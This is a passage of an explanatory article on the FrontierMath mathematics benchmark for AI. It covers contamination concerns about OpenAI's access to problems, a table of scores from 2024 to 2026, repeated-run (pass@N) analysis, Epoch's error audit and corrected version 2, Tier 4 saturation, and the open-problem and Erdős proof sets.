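Even blatant contamination can have a smaller effect than that. *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that researchers deliberately trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on 10,000 clean examples and six complete benchmarks, with each benchmark repeated three times. It scored 10.8 points higher on average than a version trained on 15,000 clean examples. The gain ranged from zero on one contest to 18 points on another. If contamination raised GPT-5.4 Pro's score on the shared problems by 10.8 points, the FrontierMath comparison would have only about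 a 30% chance of reaching statistical significance.

The observed difference is almost the same size as that average. Chance alone would produce a difference this large in about one test in six, so it doesn't make contamination likely. Although the difference is not statistically significant, Epoch has not ruled out an effect, because the results fit anything from a 4-point disadvantage on the shared problems to a 25-point advantage. Readers who want a score that OpenAI's copy of the solutions could not have affected can use the 42% from the held-out set, which has a margin of about 13 points either way.

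On Tier 4, by contrast, GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the held-out problems. It solved 18 of the 48 problems, and 11 of those were in the held-out set, compared with the seven or eight expected if they were spread evenly. Fisher's exact test, which suits small numbers like these, counts all the ways that 18 solved problems could fall among the 28 shared and 20 held-out ones. About 7% of them are at least as lopsided as the real split, in either direction.

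The two earlier models show the same pattern. Five of the eight Tier 4 problems that GPT-5 Pro solved at least once were in the held-out set, and Epoch AI reported "no evidence of over-fitting" in GPT-5.2 Pro's result. However, successive OpenAI models tend to solve the same problems, so the three results are not independent and together are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

OpenAI's access can't explain why its models do better on problems it was not given. The most likely explanation, apart from luck, is that the 20 held-out problems are easier for AI. But if they are easier, the comparison could also hide contamination. Suppose an uncontaminated model would solve 55% of the held-out problems and 15% of the shared ones. If contamination added 10 points on the shared problems, the result would be 25% against 55%, which is what Epoch found.

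Results from other companies' models could settle this. If Google's and Anthropic's models also do much better on the held-out problems, those problems are easier, and any contamination would show up as OpenAI's models doing unusually well on the shared ones. Epoch must have the data, since it records which problems each model solves. Its post on GPT-5 Pro also covered Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, but it reported separate scores for the shared and held-out problems only for the OpenAI model.

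Another way to check is to look at the many problems with errors in version 1, which was used for all these comparisons. Where Epoch's answer was wrong, a model that worked the problem out would usually disagree with it, while one that had memorised the solution might repeat the mistake. A cluster of repeated mistakes on shared problems would be much stronger evidence than a 10-point difference in scores. What is known so far slightly favours OpenAI. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI found more errors in the benchmark than expected during its own testing. A company whose models simply repeated the official answers would have been less likely to notice them.

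### Scores from companies without access

Other companies later reached similar scores without seeing the problems in advance. In Epoch's tests, a June 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 10% on Tiers 1-3, the same as the released o3 had scored two months earlier, even though Epoch marked 21 of the 290 problems wrong because of technical failures. Gemini 3 Pro later reached 38%. Gemini 3 Pro also held the Tier 4 record of 19% until January 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model*.

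OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 87.8% on the corrected Tier 4, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 83.0%. That is a lead of two problems out of 41 private ones. henry gives Claude 90.2%, which would be one more problem solved. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 97.6%, missing one problem.

A company without access could therefore do about as well as OpenAI, so OpenAI's recent scores can be explained without its access. But without access, OpenAI might have scored a few points lower or improved more slowly, and comparing different companies' models could not reveal that.

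OpenAI's models have also done well on problems that OpenAI could not have obtained through Epoch. First Proof (2026), an independent project, gave GPT-6 Astra ten research problems in October, and expert reviewers judged seven of its answers correct. GPT-6 Astra also solved 3% of the 68 problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, while the other four AIs tested solved none. Those problems were unsolved when they were chosen, so there were no solutions to leak, and a proof-checking program verified the results.

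None of this is strong evidence about o3's score in December 2024. Google soon matched the 10% that Epoch measured for the released version, so that score looks ordinary. The 25% came from a model and set-up that no outsider tested on FrontierMath, at a time when no rival was above about 2%. Later progress makes the 25% more believable, because it shows that ordinary improvements could take models well past that score. But it can't show whether OpenAI reached 25% honestly in 2024, and the main direct evidence is still McAleese's denial that the company had used FrontierMath data to develop o3.

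If OpenAI kept the December model, Epoch could still test it on the 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1-3, using the original settings. A score near 25% would largely clear OpenAI of having trained o3 on the solutions. A score near 10% would be 15 points lower, just enough to be statistically significant at these lower success rates.

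## How scores rose from 2% to near the maximum, 2025 to 2026

The best score on Tiers 1-3 rose from 2% in November 2024 to 87% in June 2026. The best score on Tier 4, which Epoch released in July 2025, reached 97.6% in September 2026. In between, Epoch corrected or removed 42% of the problems, so scores on versions 1 and 2 are not directly comparable.

| Date | System | Tiers 1-3 | Tier 4 | Version | Source of score |
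| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nov 2024 | Best of six models | 2% | – | 1 (early set) | Epoch |
| 2025 | o4-mini | 19% | – | 1 | Epoch |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 | 29% | – | 1 | Epoch |
| Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | – | 13% | 1 | Epoch |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | 19% | 1 | Epoch |
| Jan 2026 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 31% | 1 | Epoch |
| Early 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | 38% | 1 | Epoch |
| May 2026 | AI co-mathematician (Google DeepMind) | – | 48% | 1 | Epoch |
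| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 87% | 88% | 2 | Epoch |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 83.0% | 2 | OpenAI |
| Sept 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 87.8% | 2 | OpenAI |
| Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 97.6% | 2 | OpenAI |

Some of these systems had far more computation than others. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of the same name, in which a coordinator divides the work among AI agents that search the literature, write code and review each other's arguments. Many of the agents run on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which scored 19% on Tier 4 by itself. Epoch's staff entered the problems themselves so that the developers could not see them. But the system had up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit, so part of its lead came from having more time and computation.

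Anthropic's rise was the steepest. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that Claude models were weaker at mathematics than their general ability would suggest (*AI in math*). A month later Claude Fable 5 led both parts of FrontierMath, though its lead on Tiers 1-3 was not clear. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), which relays figures from a secondary leaderboard, lists GPT-5.5 Pro at 87.7% and Fable 5 at 87.0% on those tiers, each with a margin of error of about two points. On Tier 4 it lists GPT-5.5 Pro about ten points behind Fable 5.

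### Repeated runs and the limit Epoch guessed in 2025

A model may fail a problem because it lacks the ability or because it had a bad run, and a single score cannot distinguish the two. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) tried to separate them using pass@N, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in N attempts. If pass@N is much higher than the score from one attempt, the model can solve many problems but does so unreliably. This method works on FrontierMath because lucky guesses are rare, whereas on a multiple-choice test a model could eventually get every question right by guessing.

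Epoch ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1-3, with ten times its usual token budget. OpenAI ran ChatGPT Agent, which can search the web, 16 times, and Epoch graded the answers.

| Attempts per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 29% | 35% | 39% | 43% | 45% | 46% |
| ChatGPT Agent | 27% | 34% | 40% | 45% | 49% | no data |

GPT-5's pass@N rose by 5.4 points with the first doubling of attempts but only 1.5 with the last, and Epoch concluded that it would probably level off below 50%. Earlier work on other benchmarks had suggested that pass@N grows with the logarithm of N, so each doubling would add the same amount and enough attempts would solve nearly every problem.

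As a check, Epoch picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and gave it 100 more attempts at each. It solved none. This rules out a large number of problems that GPT-5 solves once in fifty tries, but there could still be many that it solves very rarely. Epoch gives the example of a ten-step problem where the model gets each step right half the time, and so solves the whole problem once in 1,024 attempts. If all ten problems were like that, the thousand extra attempts would still produce no solutions 38% of the time.

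Epoch then pooled all its runs of models from several developers. Together, the runs had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%. The models mostly solved the same problems, and the 32 runs of GPT-5 added only one that no other model had solved. ChatGPT Agent added 14, probably because it could look up obscure results.

Epoch AI arrived at its guess of 70% by adding to that 57% another 7 points for what further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent might add, and 6 for all the other models. The 6 points were an assumption, which Epoch AI called "guesswork territory".

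The guess was that the models of October 2025 would not pass 70% even with unlimited attempts. Claude Fable 5's 87% does not refute it, because Fable 5 is a later model and took a corrected test. Only rerunning the old models on the old problems could refute it.

Epoch also proposed interpreting a new model's gains by checking whether any older model had already solved the same problems at least once. If most had been solved before, the new model is more reliable, while problems solved for the first time show new ability. GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% on Tiers 1-3 is below the 57% that earlier models had collectively solved, so greater reliability could account for all of it. On Tier 4, GPT-5.2 Pro clearly showed new ability as well, solving four problems that no earlier model had solved, along with 11 of the 13 that earlier models had.

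Epoch AI ran the ordinary GPT-5.4 model ten times on Tier 4, and it solved 38% of the problems in at least one run. GPT-5.4 Pro, which uses more computation on each problem, solved 38% in a single run. The Pro version's advantage therefore seems to have been mostly greater reliability.

### The audit and version 2

Epoch AI's early estimates of the error rate were much too low. At launch, it found errors in about 1 in 20 problems. In October 2025, it put the original error rate at 7%, knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems, and assumed a rate of 10% to be cautious.

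In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI found two faulty problems in Tier 4. One had an error in its grading program, which had denied five OpenAI models credit for correct answers, and the other had an error in the problem statement. Epoch AI also found that several models had lost credit for correctly answering a misstated public problem as written, because the official answer was for the question its author had meant to ask.

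On 11 May 2026 Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and said it believed most of the flags were valid. A full human review followed, and version 2 came out on 12 June. According to *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch corrected 135 of the original 350 problems, 12 of them in Tier 4, and dropped another 12, seven of them from Tier 4. These 147 problems made up 43% of Tiers 1-3 and 38% of Tier 4, the hardest tier.

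Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the errors as "small but critical" and reported that all the models' scores rose while their rankings stayed similar. One would expect this if the errors mostly caused correct work to be marked wrong. Version 1 was therefore still useful for comparing models, but it badly understated how much mathematics they could do.

GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on Tiers 1-3 of version 1 and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on version 2, but most of this apparent improvement probably came from the corrections. If no model could get credit for any of the faulty problems, the highest possible score on version 1 was about 57%, and GPT-5.4 Pro had solved nearly nine in ten of the sound problems, about level with Claude Fable 5. This is the extreme case, because a model can sometimes infer the intended question from a badly worded problem. Even if only a third of the problems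 were impossible to score on, GPT-5.4 Pro had solved about 75% of the rest.

The audit also undermines part of the October study. Epoch had subtracted its 70% limit and a 10% error rate from 100%, and concluded that about 20% of the problems were sound but out of reach. With an error rate of 43%, there may have been hardly any such problems. The models had solved 57% of the set by then, and about 57% of the set was free of errors. The solved problems and the error-free problems are unlikely to be exactly the same, but wrong answers in the answer key may partly explain why GPT-5's curve flattened, since more attempts would not help on those problems.

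In October 2025, Epoch projected that a model would reach 70% on Tiers 1-3 in the first half of 2026. Fable 5 passed that mark 18 days before the deadline, but on version 2 of the benchmark. A score of 70% may have been impossible on version 1, which makes the forecast harder to judge.

### How much of the Tier 4 jump came from the corrections

Two systems have published Tier 4 scores on both versions, allowing a rough check. Version 1 had 48 private problems. Epoch removed seven and corrected 12, leaving 41 in version 2, of which 29 are unchanged if the two public samples needed no correction. If a system does equally well on the unchanged problems in both versions, removing the faulty problems raises its score a little, and the corrected problems can add at most 12 correct answers.

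| System | Version 1 | Same answers, 7 problems removed | Plus all 12 corrected problems | Reported on version 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 of 48 (48%) | at most 56% | at most 85% | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 of 48 (35%) | at most 41% | at most 71% | 72.5% to 75% |

The AI co-mathematician's version 2 score, the first of GPT-5.5's two version 2 scores, and GPT-5.5's version 1 score come second-hand from Digital Applied. The 75% comes from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*.

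The corrections can explain the AI co-mathematician's entire rise in score. The rise required solving eight of the 12 corrected problems, which is about what one would expect from a system that had already solved up to 23 of the 29 unchanged ones.

The corrections cannot comfortably explain all of GPT-5.5's gain of 37 to 40 points. For the corrections alone to account for it, the model would have needed to solve all 12 corrected problems, after solving at most 17 of the 29 unchanged ones. At that rate it should have solved about seven of the 12, for a score of 59%, so the corrections probably account for about 24 points of the gain. Epoch's published instructions and token limits are the same for both versions, which leaves luck, reasoning effort or a change in the model to explain the rest. Luck matters on a test this small. When Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice on Tier 4, it solved six problems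 each time, but only four were the same. Digital Applied is right to attribute the near-doubling of GPT-5.5's score mostly to the corrections, but a third or more of the gain seems to have another cause.

Corrections to the benchmark explain only part of Claude's improvement. The Decoder compares Fable 5's 88% with Claude Opus 4.5's score of below 10% in early 2026, without mentioning that the older score is from version 1. Opus 4.5 had solved at most four problems on that version. Even if it had also solved every corrected problem, it would have scored only 39% on version 2, and about 14% is more realistic.

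### Saturation, and how models solved the problems

GPT-6 Astra's 97.6% corresponds to 40 of the 41 private problems. OpenAI published the figure, but the version 1 terms did not give it the statements of the held-out Tier 4 problems, so Epoch presumably took part in the test. OpenAI's announcement quotes Greg Burnham, a researcher at Epoch: "end of one era, start of another." According to henry's article in QbitAI, Astra solved the last problem no AI had previously solved, and Epoch declared Tier 4 saturated.

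AI systems came close to the maximum score on Tier 4 in about fourteen months, much sooner than Epoch had expected. Zheng and colleagues quote Epoch's description of the problems, "with some potentially remaining unsolved by AI for decades". Bartosz Naskręcki, who had expected AI to need two to three years for most of the tier, saw GPT-5.4 solve one of his problems in early 2026.

GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every earlier model. In a preliminary analysis, Epoch AI found that the model had apparently come across a 2011 preprint, unknown to the problem's author, that let it skip much of the intended work. The answer counts because Epoch allows models to look up papers, and finding a result that a specialist had missed is a useful research skill. But solving the problem this way is weaker evidence that the model could have done the original mathematics.

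Epoch AI asked other authors about solutions from the GPT-5 family. The combinatorialist Jay Pantone said that the solutions to two of his problems were valid but relied on numerical shortcuts he had not intended. Ken Ono was mostly favourable about a solution to his problem but found the written explanation insufficiently rigorous. The best evidence of real ability came from the topologist Joel Hass. After a model solved his problem, he suggested a harder formulation, and GPT-5.2 Pro solved that too. One author whose problem was still unsolved thought the models were making a plausible but false assumption without trying to prove it, when an attempt might have revealed the error.

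Such cases make it hard to say exactly what the 97.6% score measures, but shortcuts are unlikely to explain most of it. Mathematicians were also finding AI useful in their research by then. Epoch AI found that 25% of mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

### Problems that nobody had solved

Every FrontierMath problem in Tiers 1-4 has an answer that its author already knew, but FrontierMath: Open Problems, which Epoch launched with a pilot of 14 problems in January 2026, has only unsolved ones. Since a program has to check each proposed solution, Epoch chose problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 whose roots have a particular set of symmetries, the Mathieu group M₂₃. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists, and a computer could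 quickly verify one, but no known search method can find it.

The contributors rated how much a solution to each problem would matter, from "moderately interesting" through "solid result" and "major advance" to "breakthrough". They also guessed how long the best-placed mathematician would need to have a 50% chance of solving it. The guesses ranged from a week to ten years, and the contributors warned that they might be no better than noise.

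At first, the models solved none of the open problems. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve easier variants with known answers. On the open problems, they tended to try brute-force optimisation where a new concept was probably necessary, or recognised that the problem was open and gave up. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved none.

Kevin Barreto and Liam Price got the first solution from an AI system in March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. The problem was a conjecture from a 2019 paper by Will Brian and Paul Larson, who had tried several times since to prove it. Brian had rated the problem "moderately interesting", the lowest category. He planned to write up the solution for publication.

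Epoch expanded the set in July 2026, and Adamczewski and Bloom give its size as 50 problems. Epoch now runs each model four times per problem and counts a solution in the headline chart only after a mathematician confirms it. The set has no percentage score to compare with Tier 4, because Epoch removes solved problems and estimates that 10-40% may have no solution of the required kind. Epoch used to credit AI only for completely autonomous work. On 16 September it added a "human + AI" label, after several cases in which people had directed the work but would probably not have succeeded without AI.

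FrontierMath Erdős tests models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose them. A model has 72 hours and a budget of $300 to prove or disprove each one. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 3% by solving two problems, one for $218 and the other for $247. The four models that solved none were Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

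Astra's budget was in effect more than $300. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so Epoch calculated its spending using GPT-5.6 Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half as high. Astra's failed attempts therefore cost $545 to $572 each. Epoch corrected for this by counting only solutions that cost at most $300 at Astra's actual prices, which excluded a third solution that cost $405.

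That third solution settled one of Erdős's oldest questions, from 1931. He considered sets of n positive whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, and asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. The powers of two (1, 2, 4, 8 and so on) form such a set, and the largest is half of 2ⁿ. The best earlier construction had lowered the fraction to about 0.22. Astra proved that it can be as small as one likes, so the answer is no.

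Epoch also made further attempts with larger budgets and different set-ups. Over all attempts Astra solved five of the 68 at least once:

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost per solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

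Over repeated attempts, Astra solved two problems every time and three only sometimes, the same distinction seen with pass@N. Epoch made another 172 attempts at 56 of the remaining problems, two to five per problem, and none succeeded. All the attempts together cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run.

The gap between 97.6% on Tier 4 and 3% on FrontierMath Erdős reflects more than the difference between known and unknown mathematics, because FrontierMath Erdős also requires a much more laborious kind of answer. The model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. An ordinary paper can cite a known theorem in one line, but a Lean proof can use the theorem only if someone has already written its proof in Lean. Otherwise the model has to write that proof too. When an OpenAI model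 resolved Erdős's unit distance conjecture in May 2026, its written proof was 18 pages long. The later Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines, mainly because it needed a deep result that was missing from Lean's library.

A model can find a correct argument and still score zero because it exhausts its budget while formalising it. Adamczewski and Bloom accept that their scores may substantially underestimate mathematical ability. The other four models scored zero because they could not produce a complete Lean proof for $300, but they may still have been able to solve some of the problems.

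Others have continued to solve problems. By late October 2026, Adamczewski and Bloom's benchmark page listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved. That total includes solutions by anyone, with or without AI, so it is not a model's score. None of the models Epoch had tested by 29 October could have learned these solutions in training, since their latest published training cutoff was June. For later models, Epoch can exclude problems solved before the cutoff and compare all models on the rest.
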